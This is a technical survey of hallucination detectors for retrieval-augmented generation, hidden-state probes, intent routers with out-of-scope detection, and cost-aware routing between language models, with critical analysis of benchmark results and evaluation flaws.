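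LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, its developers' best detector, is a generative model with 2 billion parameters that reads up to 32,768 tokens. Its 145,250 training examples include RAGTruth and the multilingual dataset PsiloQA.

| Test source | Encoder, span F1 | Generative detector, span F1 | Generative detector, answer-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.508 | 0.602 | 0.835 |
| Tool output | 0.588 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
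| Research papers | 0.579 | 0.749 | 0.942 |
| Software documentation | 0.751 | 0.866 | 0.984 |
| Wikipedia | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.974 |
| PsiloQA | 0.714 | 0.732 | 0.966 |
| RAGTruth | 0.528 | 0.574 | 0.818 |
| All | 0.642 | 0.689 | 0.921 |

The generative detector also names the type of error. If a span counts only when its broad category is right, the overall score falls from 0.689 to 0.585.

Both of the generative detector's scores are lower on RAGTruth than on code, which Kovács and colleagues call the most difficult source. RAGTruth is the only source in the table with natural errors that people marked. Scores may be higher on the other sources partly because injected errors are easy to recognise, although RAGTruth's missing labels also lower the scores on it.

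On code, the older LettuceDetect-large had a span F1 of only 0.17. The older detectors' answer-level scores were much higher, but unimpressive compared with the scores from flagging every answer. Just over half of the code answers contain an error, so flagging every answer gives a precision of 0.50, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

| Detector on code | Span F1 | Answer-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging every answer | – | 0.67 |
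| MiniCheck-7B | – | 0.67 |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 (8B) | – | 0.66 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | – | 0.63 |
| Lynx (8B) | – | 0.61 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (550B), prompted | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| LettuceDetect-mmBERT-base | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | 0.60 | 0.84 |

MiniCheck has the same precision and recall as a detector that flags everything. Most of these detectors were built for prose, where new content in an answer is suspicious. A correct code fix necessarily contains new lines, so the detector has to check whether they follow from the request and use functions that exist. Even the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron often flagged correct new code as invented.

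LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, trained with ordinary cross-entropy, reaches a span F1 of 57.4 on RAGTruth, close to the 58.3 of Apple's much larger 14B detector. The comparison is approximate because Su and colleagues average the Apple detector's score over the three tasks, while Kovács and colleagues report one overall score for LettuceDetect.

### Probes on hidden states

Activation probes are based on the idea that a model may internally represent a statement as false even while writing it. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier, SAPLMA, that uses one layer's activations to estimate whether a statement is true. They trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), SAPLMA is a small neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units.

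Later papers use the name for several variants. *LUMOS* (2026) takes the activations at the final token and chooses the layer that does best on separate data, while *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes averaging them over all tokens. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tests a version that replaces the neural network with logistic regression on the final token's activations at the chosen layer. Like the safety probes, this version computes a weighted sum and learns the weights by minimizing cross-entropy.

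Hussain and Kantarcioglu also introduce their own probe, DRIFT, which measures how the activations change between layers. For each answer, it:

1. takes the activations at four layers, 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% of the way through the model;
2. averages each layer's activations over the answer's tokens;
3. computes, for each of the six pairs of layers, the difference between the averages, its length, and the cosine of the angle between the two averages;
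4. feeds all of these numbers to a logistic regression that penalizes large weights.

If two layers had averages of (1, 2) and (1, 3), the difference would be (0, 1), which has length 1, and the cosine between the averages would be 0.99. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per layer, so DRIFT uses 6 × (8,192 + 2) = 49,164 numbers.

The differences between layers' activations add little that a simpler probe couldn't learn, because a weighted sum of those differences is also a weighted sum of the activations. Consistent with this, a version of DRIFT that concatenated the activations instead of taking differences did about as well.

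Both probes take little extra computing time if the assistant's own model has already computed the activations. Once the activations were loaded, SAPLMA took 111 milliseconds per answer and DRIFT took 1.2 seconds. Most of DRIFT's time is probably spent handling the data, because multiplying 49,164 numbers by their weights takes far less than a second. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between an answer and ten newly generated ones, needed about ten minutes of processor time per prompt with a 70-billion-parameter model.

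### PARALLAX's test of 22 methods

Hussain and Kantarcioglu suspected that many published detectors had learned to exploit the way benchmarks were built. They compared 22 methods on six datasets, using twelve models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. For the other eleven models, they ran the main probes and SelfCheckGPT on two of the datasets.

According to the paper, the prompt contains the answer text in four of the datasets, so a probe can pick up differences in wording. As a control, the researchers used a word-similarity baseline with no access to activations. The table gives AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B.

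| Dataset | Answer text in prompt | Word baseline | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Legal questions | Yes | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | No | – | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that much of the reported progress on hallucination detection comes from such cues. When they had the model write its own answers to HaluEval's questions, DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They report that without answer text in the prompt, SAPLMA and DRIFT still reached about 0.91 on HaluBench and averaged 0.88 across the twelve models. On RAGTruth, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, close to guessing.

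The last range doesn't match the full results, which include 0.39 for a method called PRISM and 0.78 for one that measures how much activations vary across ten generated answers. The paper doesn't explain the 0.78, which would be by far the best result on RAGTruth.

There is also a problem with the word baseline. Its published formula is

s = cos(tfidf(wrong answer), tfidf(reference answer)),

where tfidf lists the words in a text, with more weight on those that are rare elsewhere. The formula gives one score to a pair of answers. If both answers in each pair received that score, the correct and wrong answers would have identical sets of scores and the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The 0.98 must therefore come from some other calculation. A baseline that compares each answer with the reference would also be using information that no detector has in practice. The 0.98 is therefore weak evidence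 that wording alone reveals the label.

It is also unclear whether each HaluEval prompt contained both the correct and the wrong answer, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu say, or only one of them, as *aiXamine* (2025) says. The drop to 0.62 is better evidence for Hussain and Kantarcioglu's conclusion.

### Who wrote the answers that the probes read?

The twelve probed models wrote none of RAGTruth's answers, although the paper presents HaluBench and RAGTruth as datasets in which "the model" responds freely. RAGTruth's answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three Llama 2 models in 2023. The probes therefore measured how a model such as Llama-3.3-70B represents another model's answer while reading it. A near-chance result doesn't show that a model's activations lack a signal when the model itself hallucinates.

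Other researchers have avoided this problem. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) analyzed only the RAGTruth answers from the dataset's four open models, because it needed those models' own outputs. *LEMON* had three more models answer RAGTruth's prompts and used another language model to label the new answers.

An AUROC of 0.47 is surprisingly low, even for probes applied to other models' answers. In RAGTruth's question-answering task, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found hallucinations in 4.4% of GPT-4's answers and 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's. Ranking answers only by the hallucination rate of the model that wrote them would give an AUROC of 0.72. The labels can also be learned from the text, since Niu and colleagues' fine-tuned detector had an answer-level F1 of 68.2 on this task, compared with about 30 for flagging every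 answer. The probes probably had too little training data, since the sample had only 500 answers, 100 of which were set aside for testing. Averaging activations over a whole answer, as DRIFT does, can also hide an error that covers only a few tokens.

HaluBench may have the opposite problem, with errors that are too easy to detect. Ravi and colleagues built it from about 15,000 examples, including 10,000 from HaluEval and only 900 from RAGTruth. In another 4,000, half the answers are the correct ones from the source datasets, and GPT-4o altered the other half to introduce errors. Most of the errors are therefore synthetic, and the word baseline's score of 0.77 suggests that some of the same cues remain. DRIFT's performance also hardly improved beyond 20 training examples, which would be unusual if it had to learn a subtle internal sign of error.

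The overlap also explains why a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval did fairly well on HaluBench, with an AUROC of 0.73, while one trained on RAGTruth got 0.31 there, which is worse than guessing. The 0.91 therefore shows that probes can recognise HaluBench's mostly synthetic errors, but it is weak evidence that they can recognise errors in real use.

These AUROCs cannot be compared with LettuceDetect's or Apple's F1 scores, because AUROC measures how well a detector ranks whole answers across all thresholds, while span F1 measures how accurately it flags characters at one threshold. A fair comparison would run both kinds of detector on the same answers, written by the probed model, and report the same metric for both.

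### Failures in use

A detector can improve a system even if it misses many errors. Niu and colleagues used theirs to choose between two answers to each question, one from Llama-2-7B and one from Mistral-7B. When the choice was random, 52.4% of the chosen answers contained a hallucination. Choosing the answer with fewer flagged spans lowered this to 41.1%. Accepting only answers with no flagged spans lowered it to 19.3% of accepted answers, but left 122 of the 450 questions unanswered.

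Even a detector that checked support perfectly would miss some failures, such as those that occur when the retrieval step finds the wrong passage. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant retrieves the leaflet for a weaker tablet and correctly repeats its daily limit. The customer gets a dangerous answer, but the leaflet supports every word. Ravi and colleagues explicitly count an answer as faithful if it agrees with an irrelevant source, so a detector trained on their labels would probably let this answer pass. The system needs a separate check that the passage concerns the right product and answers the question.

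The reverse failure is flagging a correct statement because the source doesn't mention it. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, an answer correctly describes red blood cells as biconcave disks, but none of the retrieved passages mentions the cells' shape, so the detector flags the sentence, as RAGTruth's rules require. The problem is worse when the system cuts the source short. A code answer may use a real function whose definition is in a file the detector never received. Kovács and colleagues therefore added the definitions of functions that the answers used, including official descriptions of functions from outside libraries. A service that skips this step will probably produce more false alarms than their test did.

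Errors that depend on several documents are even harder to detect. Suppose a customer asks whether they can take a cold remedy with paracetamol tablets. The remedy's leaflet lists paracetamol as an ingredient, and the tablets' leaflet warns against combining them with other products that contain it. If the assistant answers, "You can take both," neither leaflet alone contradicts it. An entailment model that compares the answer with one leaflet at a time would probably, in each comparison, label it neither entailed nor contradicted. It might flag the answer as unsupported, but it would also flag the correct warning, "Don't take both."

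A detector that reads both leaflets at once could in principle connect them. Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, identify this kind of reasoning as a weakness of compact models. Their detector adds features describing how the retrieved documents' embeddings relate to each other, and they report that it performs comparably to large language models and sometimes better. They also released a test set that keeps the retrieved documents separate. It is based on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also tests detectors on HotpotQA questions but scores only whole answers, so a high score would not show whether a detector had found the faulty step or just recognised an answer that looked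 wrong.

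## Sorting queries by intent, including queries that fit no class

An intent router selects the documents, instructions or department used to handle a query, so its mistakes affect every later step. The developer writes its list of classes in advance, but customers will ask for things that aren't on the list.

### Choosing and labelling the classes

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues built the CLINC150 benchmark (*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, 2019) much as a company might build its own router. They asked crowd workers to write requests for an imagined assistant, then grouped the requests by hand into 150 intents, such as transferring money or checking whether food has spoiled. Workers then wrote more requests until each intent had 100 training examples.

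When classes overlap, people can't label some queries consistently. For *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) collected queries sent to three live chatbots. A mattress shop's chatbot had one intent for offers in general and another for its 100-night trial offer. Annotators agreed on only 73 to 80% of queries, depending on the chatbot, and Arora and colleagues say unclear boundaries between intents were a major reason. Semantic Router's documentation page *Classification Models* lists ten example classes, including both "general" and "other", and a question about train times could go in either.

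*Semantic Routing Framework for Multi-Domain Telecom Intent-Based Networking* (Tageldien, Selim and Sboui, 2026) sorts instructions for managing a telecom network into 22 classes. The classes hardest to tell apart included retrieving measurements, writing performance reports and listing services. Requests in all three use verbs such as "show" and "get" and differ mainly in the kind of output the user wants.

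A developer can merge overlapping classes if the same component handles them. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) gives each query one of 528 detailed labels, then uses a fixed mapping to reduce these to 20 classes. Anyone can reproduce the mapping, but one person did all the labelling, so the paper cannot measure whether others would have chosen the same labels.

A query can also have two purposes. If a customer writes, "My parcel is late and I've run out of my heart tablets," both the delivery and medicines classes apply. A softmax would split the probability between them, perhaps giving each about 0.5, and choosing the higher one would ignore half the message. Separate sigmoids could give both classes 0.9, so the assistant could deal with both. vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture* (2025) describes a similar problem with a router that had 14 subject classes. The router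 would classify an urgent request to review a security flaw in login code as computer science and send it to a general coding model, ignoring the urgency.

Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026), in *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, interleaved maths and code in known proportions and compared each classifier's probability of "maths" with the actual share of maths. A small network trained on the last token's activations was typically off by 24 to 27 percentage points. A simpler method, which compares the mean and variance of the activations with stored values for each class, was off by 9 to 12 points. However, a prompt can be half code by length and still have only one purpose, so tracking the proportions is not quite the same as recognising two requests.

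Some intents are rare but dangerous to miss. If five in 1,000 messages to the pharmacy report a bad reaction to a medicine, a router that sends all five to the wrong place loses only half a percentage point of accuracy. *KumbhDoot* (2026) describes a public-service assistant for mass gatherings whose router checks every query against a list of emergency phrases before classifying its intent. A match goes straight to a rule-based response. The list can miss emergencies worded in ways it doesn't include, so the classifier still needs an emergency class, preferably with a low threshold.

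### Examples written by staff and queries from real users

Staff often write a router's training examples before it has any users. For HINT3, staff studied past queries and wrote between 328 and 600 examples per chatbot. The test queries were the first messages that real users sent over 15 days. Even when the systems rejected almost no queries as uncertain, the best of the five classified only 67 to 84% of in-scope queries correctly, depending on the chatbot. Systems of this kind had scored above 90% on CLINC150.

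One mattress customer asked, "Trail option are there", meaning the trial offer. Three of the four commercial or open platforms classified this as a question about cash on delivery, probably because a training example for that intent contained the word "option". The lower scores are due to smaller training sets as well as real wording. HINT3 has an average of 8 to 21 training examples per intent, compared with 100 in CLINC150.

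Synthetic test queries can also favour a router that does worse on real ones. *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (2026) compared a set of hand-written text patterns with several prompted language models. On synthetic queries, the patterns had the highest macro-averaged F1, 65.6 against 60.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, though the difference was not statistically significant. On real student queries, Gemini scored 80.6 and the patterns 62.5. Requests for an explanation made up 44% of the real queries, and the patterns recognised only 9% of them because students rarely used the expected phrasing. The evaluation left out one intent because only four real queries had it, so a single error could have moved the average by up to 20 points.

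### Nearest neighbours, trained encoders and prompts

The simplest router compares a query with labelled examples. An encoder turns each example into an embedding in advance. When a query q arrives, the router embeds it too and copies the label of the most similar example:

label(q) = label of the example u that maximises cos(f(q), f(u)),

where f is the encoder. *KumbhDoot* does this with about 520 examples of 26 intents in English, Hindi and Marathi. A developer can add an intent by adding examples, without any training.

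A general-purpose encoder may place two queries close together because they share a subject, even if they ask for different actions. Contrastive fine-tuning corrects this by pulling examples of the same intent together. For a query a, another example p of the same intent, and the other examples p_j in the training batch, Tageldien and colleagues minimise

L = −ln [exp(cos(a, p)) / Σ exp(cos(a, p_j))],

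where the sum includes p itself. Suppose "Where's my parcel?" has a similarity of 0.6 to another delivery question and 0.5 to a question about tablets. The loss is 0.64. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.37.

The table gives the share of queries that each encoder assigned to the correct one of the 22 classes. Each test contains about 200 queries. The "new requests" belong to the known classes but aren't variants of the stored examples.

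| Encoder | Variants of stored examples | New requests | Time with a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 84.3% | 12.0% | 5 ms |
| MPNet | 85.8% | 28.0% | 12 ms |
| OpenAI's embedding model | 87.8% | 46.5% | 106 ms |
| MiniLM, fine-tuned | 93.6% | 80.5% | 5 ms |
| MPNet, fine-tuned | 94.6% | 86.0% | 12 ms |

The new requests are the fairer test because the fine-tuned encoders had probably trained on the first test's queries. The dataset had only 50 examples per class, including those set aside for that test, and Tageldien and colleagues report 53,900 training pairs, exactly the number that 50 examples in each of 22 classes would produce. The reported time for OpenAI's model is also doubtful. The model runs on a remote server, yet both parts of its time are exactly half as long when the local computer has a GPU.

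Red Hat (2026) also tested a router that sorts requests into four levels of difficulty. Fine-tuning MiniLM on 805 examples raised its accuracy from 80.4% to 98.5%. Language models had generated both the training and test examples from the same 48 handwritten prompts, so the result doesn't show how the router would do on real traffic. The test had only 204 examples, and the 95% confidence interval for the error rate after fine-tuning runs from about 0.3% to 4.2%.

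Instead of comparing examples, a developer can fine-tune an encoder with a classification head, or describe the classes to a language model in a prompt. Chen, Yang and Hayou found that each approach has a different weakness. They fine-tuned the encoder RoBERTa to separate maths, code and general text, using school word problems as the maths examples. It classified new problems from the same source perfectly but identified only 42% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition problems, as maths. Qwen3-8B, which received only a prompt, identified 99.6% of the same problems.

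The order reversed when the classes were seven branches of mathematics. RoBERTa averaged 77% across the branches, while the larger Qwen3-32B averaged 61% with a prompt and recognised only 20% of the "prealgebra" problems. The boundary between prealgebra and algebra is partly a convention of the dataset, which a model can learn better from labelled examples than from a class name. Prompting is also slower. Šléher and colleagues found that a prompted model with 8 billion parameters took seven times as long per query as the fine-tuned encoder ModernBERT.

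### Why a softmax always picks a class

None of these methods automatically detects a query that belongs to no class. A nearest-neighbour search always returns the nearest example, however distant it is. A softmax over K classes gives probabilities that add up to 1, so the highest is always at least 1/K, and the router picks that class.

That probability can also be high for an unrelated query, because a softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. Suppose the pharmacy's router produces these values:

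| | "Where's my parcel?" | "What's the capital of Peru?" |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery logit | 5 | −4 |
| Billing logit | 2 | −5 |
| Medicines logit | 1 | −1 |
| Highest softmax probability | 93.6% (delivery) | 93.6% (medicines) |
| Highest sigmoid probability | 99.3% | 26.9% |
| Energy | −5.07 | 0.93 |

For the question about Peru, all the evidence is weak, but medicines is the least unlikely class. A threshold on the highest softmax probability would treat the two queries identically. Separate sigmoids would distinguish them, and so would the energy score,

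E = −ln Σ exp(s_i),

where s_i are the logits. A high energy means that every logit is low.

Adding 10 to every logit lowers the energy by 10 but leaves the softmax probabilities and the training loss unchanged. Ordinary softmax training therefore does not directly keep the energy of unrelated queries high. Energy often works in practice, but the developer has to check it on data.

### Thresholds, "other" classes and distances

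CLINC150 includes 1,200 out-of-scope queries, of which 1,000 are for testing. Many resemble requests the assistant does support, such as "create a contact labeled mom". Larson and colleagues tried three remedies with BERT, an encoder:

| Remedy | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" class, 100 training examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| "Other" class, 250 training examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
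| Threshold on the highest probability | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Separate in-or-out classifier first, 250 examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |

Overall accuracy can hide recall this low. Suppose the pharmacy's router receives 1,000 queries, 900 in scope and 100 out of scope. It routes 95% of the in-scope queries correctly and catches 40 of the out-of-scope queries. That makes 855 + 40 = 895 correct decisions, an accuracy of 89.5%, yet it misroutes 60 of the 100 out-of-scope queries. A more cautious router might route 90% of the in-scope queries correctly and catch 80 of the out-of-scope queries. Its accuracy would be slightly lower, 89.0%, but it would misroute only 20 out-of-scope queries.

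More examples of "other" helped BERT, but they are hard to collect. When Larson and colleagues asked workers for out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the results were out of scope. A bigger problem is that nobody can collect examples of requests that nobody has foreseen. In 2020, a customer asked HINT3's mattress shop, "Covid19 how can you deliver", which no set of "other" examples written in 2019 would have included. The shop had no intent for this, and all four platforms classified it as a request to check whether the shop delivered to a postcode.

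Distance methods need only in-scope examples for training. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, split the embeddings of each intent's examples into two clusters, since people can express one intent in quite different ways. Each cluster gets a radius

r = μ + λσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from its examples to its centre. The router rejects a query that lies outside every cluster. With μ = 10, σ = 2 and λ = 1, the radius is 12, so a query at a distance of 11 is accepted and one at 15 is rejected unless another cluster contains it.

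Changing λ reduces one error but increases the other. Xu and colleagues used 0.5 for CLINC150. If the distances followed a normal distribution, about 31% of a cluster's own examples would lie outside the resulting radius, although other clusters would accept some of them.

Xu and colleagues report a higher out-of-scope F1 for their method than for the seven others they tested. Every method's F1 fell as they treated more of the dataset's intents as known and fewer as out of scope. They attribute this to greater overlap between known and unknown intents, but part of the fall probably occurred because out-of-scope queries made up a smaller share of the total, which lowers F1 even if the router's error rates stay the same.

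A prompted language model can reject queries that fit no intent if the prompt includes an out-of-scope label, as in *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025). *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to reject such queries without collecting any examples of them. Each training example pairs an in-scope query with three candidate intents. In half of the examples, all three candidates are wrong and the correct output is "out of scope". In use, a small encoder classifies each query first and passes only the uncertain ones to the language model, along with the three most likely intents.

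They tested the system on real queries from a deployed service with 42 intents. When the language model checked every query, this training raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70% and in-scope accuracy from 77% to 86%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so the service could have handled roughly half of the rejected queries. On CLINC150, *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* reports an out-of-scope F1 of 0.735. Detection has improved since 2019, but these systems still make many more errors on out-of-scope queries than on in-scope ones.

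### GQR-Bench

Šléher and colleagues built GQR-Bench to measure both how well a router sorts queries and how well it rejects those that fit no class. The router trains on questions about law, finance and health. The test contains 9,000 more of these questions and about 13,500 texts from seven other datasets that the router may not train on. Five of these datasets consist of toxic, offensive or hateful text, including one in Danish and one in Slovak. The other two contain general-knowledge and machine-learning questions.

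The GQR-Score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on the three target subjects and the average share of texts rejected in the other seven datasets:

GQR-Score = 2 × A_in × A_out / (A_in + A_out).

In the pharmacy example, the router with 89.5% accuracy would score 0.56 and the more cautious one 0.85, because the harmonic mean stays low when either part is low.

| Router | Target questions routed correctly | Other texts rejected | GQR-Score | Time per query |
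|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 95.7% | 88.0% | 91.7 | 63 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 95.7% | 87.9% | 91.6 | 667 ms |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% | 87.7 | 4 ms |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.75 | 93.7% | 73.3% | 82.3 | 4 ms |
| fastText | 95.8% | 68.9% | 80.1 | 0.09 ms |
| Embedding similarity (MiniLM) | 90.0% | 42.5% | 57.7 | 35 ms |
| ModernBERT, threshold 0.99 | 99.9% | 19.7% | 33.0 | 9 ms |

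WideMLP, a small neural network that ignores word order, comes within four points of the best language model and takes a fraction of the time. Šléher and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't assume they need a language model for routing. But WideMLP's result depends heavily on its threshold, and a developer without out-of-scope examples couldn't have known in advance that 0.99 would work best.

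ModernBERT is almost perfect on the target subjects but accepts four fifths of unrelated queries, even with separate sigmoids and a threshold of 0.99. Sigmoids therefore let the router reject a query but don't ensure that it will. Whether this makes ModernBERT the worst choice depends on how common unrelated queries are. If they were only 5% of traffic, its overall accuracy would be 95.9%, slightly above Llama-3.1-8B's 95.3%. The GQR-Score gives both kinds of query equal weight, which makes sense only if unrelated queries are common or if misrouting one is much worse than misrouting an ordinary query.

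The rejection figures also come mostly from text that looks nothing like a question about law, finance or health. Llama-3.1-8B rejected 98% of one hate-speech dataset but only 46% of the machine-learning questions. A pharmacy is less likely to receive hate speech than polite questions on related subjects, such as pet medicines.

### A router tested on its own training data

In March 2026, developers of the vLLM project's router reported a flaw in the evaluation of its classifier, which sorts queries into 14 subjects (*bug: default domain classifier underperforms on unseen data*, 2026, issue 1,485 in the project's GitHub repository). The training script and the earlier evaluation both used the 12,032 exam questions in the test split of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was about 82% in that evaluation and 78.2% on 14,042 questions from the older exam set MMLU, which the developers described as unseen.

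Because of the leak, the 82% is not a valid estimate of performance on new queries, whatever the second test shows. But the difference of about four points doesn't measure how much the leak inflated the score, because the two tests also differ in other ways, including their mix of subjects and their labels. The classifier scored 94.4% on law but 46.5% on business, and giving all 14 subjects equal weight would raise its MMLU accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%, closing half of the gap. The developers also had to map MMLU's 57 subjects to the router's 14, and a doubtful mapping would count as an error by the classifier.

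The comparison may also understate the leak. Many MMLU-Pro questions come from MMLU, so some of the 14,042 questions were probably in the training data after all. A cleaner test would hold out part of MMLU-Pro, train on the rest, and compare accuracy on the two parts.

Even that would measure performance only on exam questions. vLLM also tested the classifier on 994 queries, nearly all handwritten, in several styles. It classified 74.5% of the academic queries correctly but only 60.0% of those written the way people usually type. The two groups contain different questions, so some of this gap may come from difficulty rather than style. Writing each question in both styles would isolate the effect of style.

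## Sending each query to the cheapest adequate model

To train a model router, a developer has to run the candidate models and measure how well they do, because nobody can reliably tell from a question whether a small language model will answer it correctly. By contrast, a person can read a question about a parcel and decide that it belongs in the delivery class.

### Oracle labels, preference labels and quality predictions

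An oracle label names the cheapest model that answers a query adequately. To produce one, the developer:

1. sends the query to every candidate model;
2. grades each answer with an answer key, a person or another language model;
3. sets a standard for "adequate", such as full marks;
4. picks the cheapest model that meets the standard.

Suppose the pharmacy has three models, which cost 1, 5 and 20 units per answer.

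| Query | Small | Medium | Large | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Where's my parcel?" | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Small |
| "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" | Inadequate | Adequate | Adequate | Medium |
| "My kidneys are weak. Which of my six medicines need a lower dose?" | Inadequate | Inadequate | Adequate | Large |
| "What's the white pill I found in my coat?" | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate | None |

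Following the labels for the first three queries gives adequate answers and costs 26 units, compared with 60 for always using the large model. The developer must either drop the fourth query from the training data or label it by some other rule.

A router that always followed these labels would be an oracle router. Its accuracy is the share of queries that at least one model gets right, which is an upper limit for any real router. Lucky guesses inflate this limit. If nine models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right 92.5% of the time, so the oracle's accuracy would be 92.5%.

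Some earlier routers learned from preference labels instead. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained the routers in *RouteLLM* on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Votes on any one pair of models were scarce, so they grouped the models into tiers and treated the top two tiers as "strong" and the third as "weak". Their routers predict the probability that the strong model's answer would win, and use the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold. However, a vote for the strong model doesn't show that the weak model's answer was inadequate. A customer might prefer the strong model's friendlier reply about a parcel even if the weak model's reply was just as useful.

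A router can also predict each model's quality separately, then choose between the models. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) recommends evaluating routers in this form because it shows how they perform at every trade-off between quality and cost. Separate predictions also keep the information that several models were adequate, which a single oracle label discards. If a price changes, the developer only has to update the cost used to choose a model, whereas with oracle labels they might have to recompute the labels and retrain the router.

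### Trading quality against cost

For a query x, Li's objective is to choose the model m with the highest

s(x, m) − λ × c(x, m),

where s is the quality of the answer, c is its cost, and λ is the amount of quality that one unit of cost is worth. Suppose the router predicts that the pharmacy's three models have a 70%, 92% and 97% chance of answering a query adequately.

| λ | Small | Medium | Large | Choice |
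|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.699 | 0.915 | 0.950 | Large |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.77 | Medium |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | −1.03 | Small |

Plotting average quality against average cost for many values of λ gives the router's cost–quality curve. Randomly splitting queries between two models gives results on the straight line between the two models' points, so a router is useful only where its curve lies above every such line.

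For routers with two models, Ong and colleagues define the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (router's quality − weak model's quality) / (strong model's quality − weak model's quality).

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong one 80% and the router 75%, the PGR is 0.75. A router that always used the strong model would have a PGR of 1 but save no money, so the PGR needs to be reported with the share of queries sent to the strong model. Averaging the PGR over all shares from 0 to 100% gives the average performance gap recovered (APGR), which is about 0.5 for random routing.

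The best router in *RouteLLM* had an APGR of 0.80 on MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions, and recovered half the performance gap by sending 13% of queries to GPT-4. On the exam set MMLU, the routers trained only on Chatbot Arena votes scored between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as random routing. Adding about 1,500 MMLU questions, labeled from the answer key, raised the scores to between 0.57 and 0.60. These questions made up less than 2% of the training data, so a small number of relevant examples can help a lot.

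### When the grader is wrong

Every oracle label depends on the grades in step 2. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, studied how grading errors affect the labels. They ran 51,689 queries through four of Google's Gemma 4 models, for a total of 206,756 query–model pairs. The queries came from six datasets covering general knowledge, medicine, code, instructions and chat. One of the four models also served as the judge and graded every answer 0, 1 or 2. The oracle label was the smallest model that scored 2.

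Two of the datasets, MMLU and the medical exam set MedQA, have answer keys. For these, Garg and Sagtani also checked whether the letter each model chose matched the key.

| Model | MMLU, judge | MMLU, exact match | MedQA, judge | MedQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B (smallest) | 42.4% | 53.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| 4B | 47.3% | 62.1% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 26B | 54.5% | 77.0% | 84.4% | 78.4% |
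| 31B (largest) | 58.3% | 82.1% | 88.8% | 83.3% |

On MMLU, the judge gave the largest model full marks on 58.3% of questions, but the model chose the right letter on 82.1%. Part of this gap arises because the exact-match figures leave out answers with no readable letter. Counting those answers as wrong would lower the model's exact-match score to about 77.7%, still 19 points above the judge's figure.

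The direction of the error also varies. The judge understated the largest model's advantage over the smallest on MMLU (15.9 points instead of 28.9) and overstated it on MedQA (50.7 points instead of 40.4). On MedQA, it scored the two largest models too high, as they wrote fluent medical explanations even when they chose the wrong letter.

Two other problems affected the grades. Garg and Sagtani limited answers to 256 tokens on MMLU, which cut off 65% of them, and to 512 on MedQA, which cut off 57%. The judge usually gave an unfinished answer a 0 or 1, even if the model had already found the right option. Some answers also had no letter that the exact-match program could read, including 12.4% of the smallest model's answers on MMLU and 5.4% of the largest model's. Most of these had also been cut off.

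By the judge's grades, all four models failed on 17.0% of the queries. Garg and Sagtani argue that grading problems inflate this figure, but the evidence is mixed. Their exact-match estimate of this share is lower than the judge's on MMLU (17.9% versus 20.5%) but much higher on MedQA (16.7% versus 3.0%). Both exact-match estimates are the largest model's error rate, so they include questions that a smaller model got right.

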